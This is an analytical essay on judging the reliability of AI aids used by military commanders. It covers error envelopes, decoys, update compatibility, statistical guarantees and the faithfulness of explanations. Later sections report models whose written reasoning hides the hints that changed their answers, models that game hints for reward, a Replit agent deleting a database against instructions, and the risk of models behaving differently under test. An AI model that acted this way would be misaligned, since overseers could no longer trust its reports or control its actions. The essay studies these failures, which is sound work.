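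A commander in Kuwait could have noticed some of the warning signs without statistics. An envelope that testers measured with everything working does not cover a battery with missing codes and a poor link to its headquarters, or a ship with faulty equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that key systems had been failing for weeks. The Navy's summary, from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, gives more weight to human factors, citing too little joint training with the carrier group and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser. A test with a well-drilled crew would leave out both conditions.

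After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Crews now also train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

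### An enemy who looks for the weak spot

Snow falls regardless of how well a recogniser works in it, but an enemy who learns that the recogniser often misses launchers under cover will move them there. In the winter trial, the aid missed only 30% of launchers overall because most of them stood on clear open ground. If the enemy hid every launcher, the aid would miss 60%, even though its performance in each set of conditions had not changed. A confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. For planning against a capable enemy, the useful figure is the error rate in the worst conditions the enemy can bring about.

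Jamming can change those conditions quickly. In 1988 the US military simulated jamming of radio and IFF signals in an exercise called Green Flag. When friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired" on them 50% of the time, UPI reports. With IFF working again, the rate fell to 6%. An opponent who jammed the signals could have made this type of mistake about eight times as likely without changing Patriot itself.

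Decoys work against a recogniser in a similar way. Suppose the winter aid finds 80 of 100 launchers in the open, and the enemy sets out 200 dummies. If it mistakes half of them for launchers, it now reports 180 launchers, of which only 80 are real, so the old figure of 95%, which was correct without dummies, no longer holds.

This sort of failure is hard to see on the screen, because a launcher that the aid misses produces no report. Fewer calls could mean that the launchers have left or are now under trees. A commander should be suspicious if calls dwindle while intercepted radio traffic or local informants still point to launchers in the area. As with measuring misses in a trial, the surest check is to search a sample of ground without relying on the aid, preferably including places where a clever opponent would hide.

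Before deployment, an army can hire people to play the enemy. It gives them the aid, camouflage netting and a few weeks to look for ways to make the aid fail, and records which ones worked and how long they took to find. Finding no weakness would be mildly reassuring, but a real opponent may have more time and better ideas. They should repeat the test after each campaign, since an enemy who has lost launchers to the aid will have learned something about it.

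A manual that tells every officer where the aid fails would be very useful to an enemy who captured a copy, so some secrecy is sensible, particularly about the exact trick that defeats a system. But the crews who fired in 2003 did so without the warnings they needed, and if an army hides a failure region from its own operators, they are just as exposed if the enemy discovers it independently.

### A new version

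Updates can extend an envelope, as when Maven's vendors retrained their algorithms on images from Ukraine, but they also make the old envelope out of date. Suppose the winter recogniser is updated and again makes 800 calls in the open and 200 in snow or partial cover. It now gets 720 of the calls in the open right and 190 of the others. Overall accuracy has risen from 88% to 91%, but a commander who has learned to accept calls in the open and double-check the rest will now accept 80 wrong calls instead of 40.

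In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with paid online workers. The workers judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all the advice would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

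Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it introduced errors where Marvin had previously been right. These workers did worse than they would have done without the update, because they had to unlearn what they knew about Marvin. Yet accepting every answer from the updated Marvin would have earned an average of one cent per object.

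The game was artificial, and the researchers designed it so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself. The problem may be worse for a commander than it was in the game, because the workers learned after every object whether they had been right, whereas an officer may not find out for weeks, if ever, what a vehicle really was.

Bansal and colleagues also define a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. Two updates with the same accuracy can have very different scores. For example, an old version might be right on 800 of 1,000 pictures and a new one on 850. If the old version also got the new version's 150 errors wrong, the score is 100%. If the old version got all 150 of those pictures right, the score is 650 out of 800, or about 81%.

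Real classifiers trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000 often had low compatibility between the two versions. For one simple model that predicted deaths in hospital, discrimination improved from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. Low compatibility is not inevitable, since a neural network on the same task had a compatibility score of 0.76.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors. Training normally minimises a loss L, which measures how badly the model does on the training examples. Bansal and colleagues minimise

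L + λD,

where D is the loss on just those examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much they count. They found that a developer could often gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but that high compatibility could be expensive. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, improved the trade-off by about 20% on average by tailoring the penalty to individual users, and by up to 300% for some of them. An army might not want this, since each officer's version could then need its own envelope.

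A commander is unlikely to notice an update from a handful of the aid's calls, so the screen should show the version number and the manual should list the version it describes. Before release, testers can run both versions on the same stored pictures and list the new errors by terrain and weather. They must keep those pictures away from the developers, because a version trained on them will look better in the test than it really is.

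Patriot's PDB-6 software, which the Army produced to address many of the problems of 2003, is an example of an update that needed a great deal of retesting. Hawley writes that shootdowns of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq were still far too common during its operational test. The test crews were poorly trained, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed. The Army's evaluators did conclude that operating PDB-6 required more training than the existing standard provided. Even so, the request to release the software mostly ignored the human-performance problems, another case of a known weakness being left out of the paperwork.

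### Errors without a pattern

The failures described so far happen under conditions that can be named, such as snow or an IFF outage. But a language model that summarises intelligence reports may handle 50 of them well and then leave out the only mention of a launcher in the next one, for no reason an officer can see. Even if its overall error rate were low and accurately measured, the officer would not know which summaries to doubt.

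Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure this kind of problem in agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. One of their measures is *outcome consistency*. Testers run each task several times and find the share of successes, p. They then average

(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.

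Two hypothetical planning aids both succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so it scores 1. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task and scores 0.36. Testers can study the first aid's 20 failures and may find something they have in common, such as river crossings, but the second aid's failures are random, so there is no such pattern to find.

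The second aid's mistakes are easier to catch during use. If a staff officer runs it five times on the same problem, at least one result will differ in quality from the others about two-thirds of the time. When the first aid fails, it fails in the same way on all five runs, so it looks dependable. Repeating a question can therefore reveal random errors but not consistent ones. Rewording the question may reveal some consistent errors, since Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can fail when a user says the same thing in different words.

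They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models from all the major developers had much the same problem. The paper dates from February 2026 and newer models may do better, but there is no reason to assume that reliability rises automatically with accuracy. The paper notes, citing Zhou and colleagues (2024), that a highly capable system can be unreliable. It is also possible for a less capable system to be very reliable within its envelope.

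A good confidence score could make up for the lack of a describable pattern. If the aid's confidence separated its good summaries from its bad ones, the officer could check the ones with low scores. But Rabanser and colleagues name predictability, which includes this ability, and consistency as the two areas that most need research. They also left deliberate attacks out of their tests, so their results probably overstate how reliable a system would be against a competent enemy.

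Another difficulty is that a rare error can be severe. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and recommends no combined score. It recommends that testers set minimum results in advance, run tasks repeatedly and report how frequent and severe the errors were. It also suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences, and both conditions apply to plans of attack.

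An accurate manual entry for an aid like this may give only a single error rate, with no list of safe conditions. A commander can then limit the aid to work that somebody can check, for example by requiring each line of a summary to cite the report it came from. Checking those citations takes fairly little effort and catches invented claims, but somebody has to read a random sample of the original reports to catch omissions.

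Test results apply in the field only if an aid's failures do not depend on whether it is being tested. If a model could tell a test from an operation and behaved differently in the two, its envelope would describe only its behavior in tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Random checks on its work in the field might reveal it.

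## What can understanding the case add to a known error rate?

Even if testers have measured an aid's error rates accurately, and neither the software nor the enemy has changed since, the commander still has to decide which rate applies to the vehicle on the screen.

### One vehicle, several error rates

Suppose the aid's launcher calls are right 70% of the time at the edge of woodland, 40% of the time near building work, and 95% of the time in areas that rockets came from the day before. The vehicle in the wooded valley fits all three descriptions, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, because the probability of an event depends on which class of similar events we put it in.

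In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested taking the rate from the most specific class of cases that has reliable data. This works when one class lies inside another, so for a call about woodland in winter, the rate for woodland in winter is a better guide than the rate for woodland in general. But classes that only overlap may have too few cases in common to give a reliable rate. There may be only three past calls at the edge of woodland, near building work and on the day after rocket fire, and the aid could have been right or wrong on all three without noticeably changing the rates for the larger classes.

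Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. But if we take these figures literally, Alfred must have paid. Otherwise the nine other scouts and the two other Canadians would all have paid, which makes 11 people, one more than the total who paid. None of the three percentages gives that answer, because it depends on how the groups overlap.

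Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that interpretations of probability other than long-run frequency have their own versions of the reference class problem, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that a doctor who calls a probability a degree of belief must still work out which facts ought to constrain it. A commander who says "I'm 70% sure" must do the same.

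### Why no test can guarantee each case

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible labels, guarantees that the set contains the true label often enough on average. It gives no guarantee for each vehicle, so analysts still have to choose a class. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall and still wrong for every patient under 25.

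No useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) builds on work by Lei and Wasserman and proves this for labels as well as numerical forecasts.

The difficulty is that the exact picture on the screen has never occurred before. Suppose a method usually leaves "crane lorry" out of its set of labels for this picture. Now imagine a second world identical to ours except that pictures almost identical to this one always show crane lorries. If such pictures are rare enough, a test in the second world will almost certainly include none of them. Testing would then produce the same sort of data in both worlds, so the method would usually leave out "crane lorry" in the second world too, and would usually be wrong. A method whose guarantee holds in every possible world must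 therefore nearly always include "crane lorry", and the same argument applies to every other label.

With three possible labels and a 90% guarantee for each case, the set would need at least 2.7 labels on average, so it would rule out almost nothing. Vovk notes an exception for inputs that recur exactly, because testers can then use only the matching cases. This could help with an aid that reads a panel of ten switches, but not with one that reads drone footage.

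A commander would most like to know the chance that this particular vehicle is a launcher. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that, without assumptions, a confidence interval for such a chance must stay wide no matter how much data testers collect. Suppose the true chance was 70% for every vehicle that the aid flagged at the edge of woodland. By Barber's formula, a 90% interval for one vehicle's chance would have to be at least 83 percentage points wide on average. The testers could estimate the 70% for the whole group very precisely, but they couldn't prove, without assumptions, that it applied to each vehicle.

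Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A crude way to achieve this is to guarantee 99.5% coverage overall. Failures are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in a group containing a tenth of cases, they would be only 5% of that group. This method requires much larger sets or wider intervals, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

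These results don't make individual estimates worthless, but such estimates do have to rest on an assumption, usually that similar cases have similar outcomes. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a method that uses this assumption, whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to

(log n / n)^(s/(2s + d)),

where n is the number of test cases, d is the number of features that describe a case and s measures how smoothly outcomes vary with those features. With s = 1 and two features, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data (ignoring the logarithm). With 20 features, it takes about four million times as much. An enemy can also attack the assumption directly, since a good decoy is an object that looks almost exactly like a launcher and isn't one.

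Guarantees for groups that testers choose in advance are much more practical. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that works for any finite list of groups, even if they overlap. The coverage in each group is at least the target, and exceeds it by no more than

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases).

With 20 groups, 5,000 test pictures and a 90% target, the rate for a group that makes up 5% of cases would be between 90% and 98%. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 90%.

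For the commander, this is an improvement on a single average. But separate guarantees for snow and for roadsides don't guarantee coverage for snowy roadsides unless testers list that group too. Very small groups are no use, because with eight or fewer test pictures the standard 90% procedure has to return every label. The guarantee for a group is also usually an average over all the test samples testers might have drawn, as *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes about its own guarantees, so an unlucky sample can leave a group with worse coverage. And *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) excludes unknown and newly emerging groups from its guarantee. If a commander learns that the enemy has just started using fake transmitters, the cases involving them are such a group.

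### A launcher and a radio intercept

Suppose one in five vehicles of this size in the valley is a launcher, so the odds that a given vehicle is one are 1 to 4. The aid's image recogniser is four times as likely to flag a launcher as any other vehicle. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by 4, making them 1 to 1.

A signals unit has also intercepted a transmission from the vehicle's position. In past data, such a transmission was 19 times as likely from the position of a launcher as from that of another vehicle. The aid multiplies the odds by 19 and reports a launcher at 95%. This is Bayes' rule:

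odds after the evidence = odds before × image factor × intercept factor.

Multiplying both factors is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent given the type of vehicle. The launchers that the recogniser flags must be as likely to transmit as the launchers it misses, and the same must hold for other vehicles.

| Evidence the commander counts | Calculation | Odds | Probability of a launcher |
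|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 1/4 × 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Image and intercept | 1/4 × 4 × 19 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Image and an intercept from a known decoy | 1/4 × 4 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Image and the same intercept counted twice | 1/4 × 4 × 19 × 19 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |

The third row applies if the staff know, perhaps from a prisoner, that the transmitter is a decoy. If the enemy is as likely to put a decoy beside a lorry as beside a launcher, the intercept is no longer evidence for either, but the aid still shows 95%.

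The fourth row shows a mistake that well-meaning people could easily make. A signals officer reports the transmission to the commander, not knowing that the aid uses intercepts. The commander takes this as separate confirmation and multiplies by 19 again, although nobody has learned anything new.

Either error could change the decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule for this type of choice, which is to act if the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a commander thinks striking a lorry is nine times as bad as sparing a launcher, the threshold is 9 to 1. The aid's odds of 19 to 1 exceed that, but the true odds with a decoy don't. In a village, the threshold might be 99 to 1, and the commander would strike only because of the double counting.

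This can happen even when the aid is well calibrated. If known decoys are involved in ten of every 1,000 calls scored at 95%, the aid can be right about 95% of the time overall but only half the time on those ten. To correct the score, the commander needs to know that the intercept contributed to it, and roughly how much.

### What a commander can do with a reason

Knowing why the aid gave its answer lets the commander use information the aid didn't have, such as the prisoner's story. This can help even if the staff aren't certain. If they think there is one chance in three that the transmitter is a decoy, the probability of a launcher is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 95%, or 80%.

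A reason can also expose a false premise. The patrol's report of workmen loading drainage pipe would have seemed irrelevant to someone who didn't know that the launcher label depended on a cylinder. The University of Kent's *What should be reported in medical diagnosis and prediction?* argues that a patient whose doctor gives her two years to live can draw no precise conclusions until she knows how the doctor reached that figure. That seems a little strong, since even a bare prognosis helps her decide whether to write a will. But a patient with an unusually mild form of the disease would want to know whether the doctor had taken that into account.

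Shared evidence matters whenever a person and an aid agree. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that knowing both are well calibrated isn't enough to work out what their agreement means. Suppose 120 of 180 vehicles are launchers. The aid gives a probability of 60% to 100 of the vehicles and 75% to the other 80. An intelligence officer also gives 60% to 100 vehicles and 75% to 80, but divides them differently, and both are perfectly calibrated. They both give 60% to 20 of the vehicles. Yet it's possible that none of these 20 is a launcher, because all 120 launchers could be among the 160 vehicles on which the aid and the officer give different figures.

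Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two. Averaging the probabilities can fail in this way, and so can following whoever is more confident. Certainty is an exception, so a calibrated officer who is completely sure that the vehicle is a friendly crane can safely overrule the aid. Otherwise, a guarantee requires either independent judgements or knowledge of how the two parties' judgements relate to each other and to the truth. The theorem is about the worst case, and simple averaging may work well in practice. Still, learning that the aid and the signals officer both relied on the same intercept gives the commander a little of the knowledge that a guarantee would require.

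Agarwal and colleagues found that experts make this kind of mistake. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

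The clinical history, by contrast, improved the diagnoses, which is good evidence that people can hold useful information that an aid lacks. However, the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI gave only probabilities, so the experiment didn't test whether also giving reasons would have prevented the double counting.

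If the commander knows nothing beyond what the aid has already weighed correctly, learning the aid's reasons should not change the estimated probability that its answer is right. An explanation can then do harm, for example if an officer who vividly remembers one decoy starts to discount every intercept. An explanation is also useless or harmful if it misstates what produced the output.

### Would a finer envelope do the same?

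Testers could reply that a decoy transmitter is just another condition, like snow. They could test the aid on intercepts from decoys, find that it is right half the time, and put that in the manual. For common dangers that somebody has foreseen, this is probably better than relying on an officer's judgement under pressure.

But the number of conditions soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no facts about a call make 1,024 combinations, and testing each one with 299 calls, as in the earlier calculation, would take more than 300,000 calls.

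Roth and Tolbert describe an approach that needs much less data, called *multicalibration*. A model is multicalibrated if its average prediction is close to the observed frequency in every class on a long list, even when the classes overlap. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of the number of classes, which only doubles between a thousand classes and a million. The rarest class must still be common enough to measure.

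Roth and Tolbert also explain how to settle disagreements between two models. Suppose one recogniser gives each vehicle in a group of 200 a 90% chance of being a launcher, another gives each a 50% chance, and 110 (55%) turn out to be launchers. The first recogniser was clearly wrong about that group, so engineers correct it and look for the next large group on which the two disagree. Each correction reduces the corrected model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 cases are enough to make two fairly good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases.

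This is the best version of the reply, and it would improve many envelopes. But while 34,000 cases is not a lot for a hospital group, few armies will ever have that many confirmed observations of one enemy's launchers. The models may still disagree about one vehicle in 20. Roth and Tolbert say that the method works for predictions in bulk and can't solve the reference class problem for an individual. It also can't use a fact that was never recorded, such as what the prisoner said this morning.

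The staff could instead tell the aid about the decoy. If the aid multiplies odds as in the table and has a setting for discounting an intercept, it would return 50%, and the commander would not have to do any arithmetic. But to use the setting, somebody has to understand the case well enough to realise that the intercept matters to this call.

With an aid built on a language model, the staff might avoid even that by giving it every report they have and letting it work out what is relevant. This may well become the normal way to work, but it has problems. The staff may not have time to enter what an informant told them, or may not be allowed to. The trials that measured the aid's error rate also didn't include such reports, so nobody knows how well it weighs them. And one of the reports may repeat the aid's own earlier call. For example, a patrol leader might read the call on the aid's screen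 and write "launcher reported at the tree line". If the aid takes this as independent confirmation, the software will double count the evidence instead of the staff.

So the reply works for information that testers can anticipate and collect in quantity, but it is much weaker for a fact that arrives late, concerns one vehicle, or can't leave the intelligence cell.

### Why plans are harder than classifications

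Whether a vehicle is a launcher doesn't depend on what the commander decides to do about it. If a patrol later reaches the vehicle, testers can check the aid's identification and add the result to its record. A recommended plan gives them much less evidence of whether the aid was right.

Comparable trials are scarce for military plans. An aid might label thousands of vehicles in a week, but a brigade may carry out only a handful of deliberate attacks in a whole campaign. Ten successful plans in a row would prove as little as ten correct launcher calls, and the ten may not even be comparable, since one may have been a night attack on a militia and another a river crossing against tanks. The reference class problem is therefore worse for plans, because the next one belongs to several classes with only one or two members each.

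The options a commander rejects have no observed outcome. Suppose the aid recommends the northern route, and the brigade takes its objective by that route with 12 casualties. Nobody will find out whether the southern route would have led to three casualties or 40. Even a complete record of wins and losses would therefore not show which recommendations were good and which were bad.

The record also covers only the plans that commanders accepted. If they accept 40 of an aid's 60 plans and 32 of the 40 succeed, the 80% success rate may owe a lot to their skill in rejecting the other 20. Radiology has a milder version of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that even where definitive tests exist, whether a patient gets one depends on what the radiologist recommends. Wargames and simulations can provide outcomes for plans that were never carried out, but they measure how well a plan does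 against a simulated enemy.

Staff officers can compare the aid's forecasts with their own, which is cheap, but agreement may mean very little. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied how a person can benefit from an AI forecast without knowing exactly how good the AI is. If the person did know how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, Byun and Wilder's basic model guarantees an improvement only if

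γ < δ × v,

where γ is the largest plausible overlap between the person's errors and the AI's (their covariance), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. A good forecaster has a small v, so even a modest overlap in errors removes the guarantee.

They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. On a benchmark of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Adding the AI's forecasts to properly recalibrated human ones left the average squared error unchanged at 0.154. On predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. Asking the AI to argue against the obvious answer lowered both correlations, to 0.50 and −0.34, but most other prompts made little difference.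 The study did not test military forecasts, and newer models' errors may differ from people's. But a commander whose staff and planning aid both predict that the enemy will withdraw should ask whether both rely on the same reports.

A plan also contains priorities. Take two plans for seizing a bridge, and suppose the aid's forecasts for both are accurate. The northern plan has a 90% chance of success and an expected toll of five civilian deaths. The southern plan has a 70% chance and an expected toll of one. If the aid scores plans by

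chance of success in points − w × expected civilian deaths,

the northern plan gets 90 − 5w and the southern one gets 70 − w. The aid recommends the northern plan if w is below 5 and the southern plan if it is above 5. A commander who would set w at 10 should reject the advice of an aid that uses 2, even though every forecast behind the advice is correct. No amount of testing against outcomes would reveal this as an error, because it isn't a mistaken prediction.

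Classifications involve priorities too, since engineers choose the threshold at which the aid reports a launcher. But a commander who sees calibrated odds can apply a different threshold. To apply different priorities to a plan, the commander needs the forecasts for each serious option and the weights the aid used to compare them. If the screen shows only the recommended plan, the commander can't tell whether the aid rejected the southern route because of the risk to the brigade or never evaluated it.

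Measured reliability still helps with parts of a plan. Testers can check an aid's forecasts of travel times, fuel use or river depth against thousands of ordinary movements, and the manual can give an error rate for each kind of forecast. The commander can then concentrate on premises with no such record, like a belief that the enemy will not defend the far bank. But a language model may list premises that had little to do with how it arrived at the plan, so the commander could check every one and still miss a premise the model relied on.

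## Do AI explanations show why an output was produced?

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output, rather than just a plausible reason for it. A misleading explanation can read as well as an accurate one. Decision aids can provide heat maps, counterfactuals, written reasoning, traces of their internal computation or cited evidence. Each implies a different claim about the output, so researchers need to test each differently.

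### Heat maps

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the output. If the input is a picture, software can colour each pixel by its number to make a heat map, which researchers usually call a saliency map. The simplest method uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for "launcher" and x is the list of pixel values. The gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

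The two methods can give different results for the same output. Suppose the score is 3 × cylinders + 1 × escort vehicles, and the picture shows one cylinder and four escorts. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the cylinder seems to matter more. Multiplying by the input gives 3 and 4, so the escorts seem to matter more. Both results are correct, because an extra cylinder would raise the score more than an extra escort would, and the four escorts contributed more to this score. A commander looking at a red patch on a screen would not know which of these it showed.

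Researchers often relied on how sensible the maps looked when developing such methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They replaced an image network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomized.

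Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients over scaled versions of the picture. People could still make out a bird in its map after researchers had randomised several of the model's layers. But the map had almost nothing in common with the original in a numerical comparison that took into account whether each pixel raised or lowered the score.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess at new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it had helped the network decide. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines and needs no training. A map that neatly traces a launcher could easily convince an analyst, when it may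 show only that the picture contains an object with edges.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing. Passing doesn't prove much, since the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) includes a stricter test. Researchers delete the pixels that the maps rank highest from the training pictures, train new classifiers on what is left and measure how far accuracy falls. A sharp fall means the deleted pixels mattered. The methods in that paper passed both tests. But the stricter test measures a method's average performance over many pictures, using classifiers that nobody will deploy, so it can't confirm that the map for one vehicle is right.

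Some researchers also score heat maps numerically, and those scores need checking too. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored a paper on this problem, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019).

### Counterfactuals

The analyst who hid the cylinder and got "heavy lorry" was using a *counterfactual*, a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software can search for the smallest such change:

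minimise distance(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x),

where x is the real picture and x′ is the altered one.

Anyone with access to the aid can test a counterfactual by running the aid on x′ and seeing whether the label changes. Interpreting the result is much harder. A grey box over the cylinder makes a picture unlike any in the training data, so the label may change because of the box rather than because the cylinder is hidden. The analyst can guard against this by putting boxes of the same size elsewhere in the picture, or by painting an empty lorry bed over the cylinder instead. Dozens of other small changes, some invisible to a person, may also flip the label, and the screen will probably show only one change.

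Hiding one thing at a time can also miss causes. Suppose the aid reports a launcher whenever it finds at least two of three cues: a long cylinder, escort vehicles and a raised mount. If all three are present, hiding any one leaves the label unchanged. The analyst might conclude that none of them mattered, although together they produced the label. The analyst would have to hide the cues in pairs to discover this, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cues.

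Counterfactuals also work on text. If the prompt includes a colonel's note that reads "I expect them to withdraw", the staff can ask the question several times with the note and several times without it.

### Written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. The model produces each word from the prompt and the words already written, so the reasoning can shape the answer. But nothing in this process ensures that the written reasoning mentions everything else that shaped the answer.

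In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by planting biases in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or put errors in it, and models could still reach the right answer, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. In those cases the answer can't have depended much on the written reasoning.

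Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

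Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists the six hints: an opinion expressed by the user, an earlier answer in the conversation from the model itself, ten worked examples in which a black square always marked the chosen option, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a leaked piece of grading code, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hints, also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an officer has no reason to trust an explanation more because it is long and looks careful. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

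### Newer models, and how much the judge matters

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, and the rate had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the model. Young's more explicit hints could explain the difference, but the model may also have changed, and the two studies may have judged acknowledgement differently.

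The judging makes a surprisingly large difference. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers. A keyword search found acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Keywords followed by a panel of three AI judges gave 82.6%, and a single stricter AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. Two of the methods give these results by type of hint:

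| Hint | Strict AI judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the most openly acknowledged hint under one method and the second least under the other, probably because the keyword stage accepted any text that mentioned the professor's view, while the strict judge also required the answer to depend on it. A commander needs to know what the answer was based on, so the strict judge's result is the relevant one.

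By the strict judge's figures, models were worst at acknowledging an expert's opinion and their own earlier answers. Both will be common in a headquarters, where officers type their views into prompts and an aid that updates an assessment every hour has its previous one as input. The models were tested on exam questions, so the percentages may not carry over to military assessments, but the pattern is worrying.

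A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the affected responses acknowledged the hint in the working, but only about 28.6% did so in the answer shown to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also mentions reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while using one.

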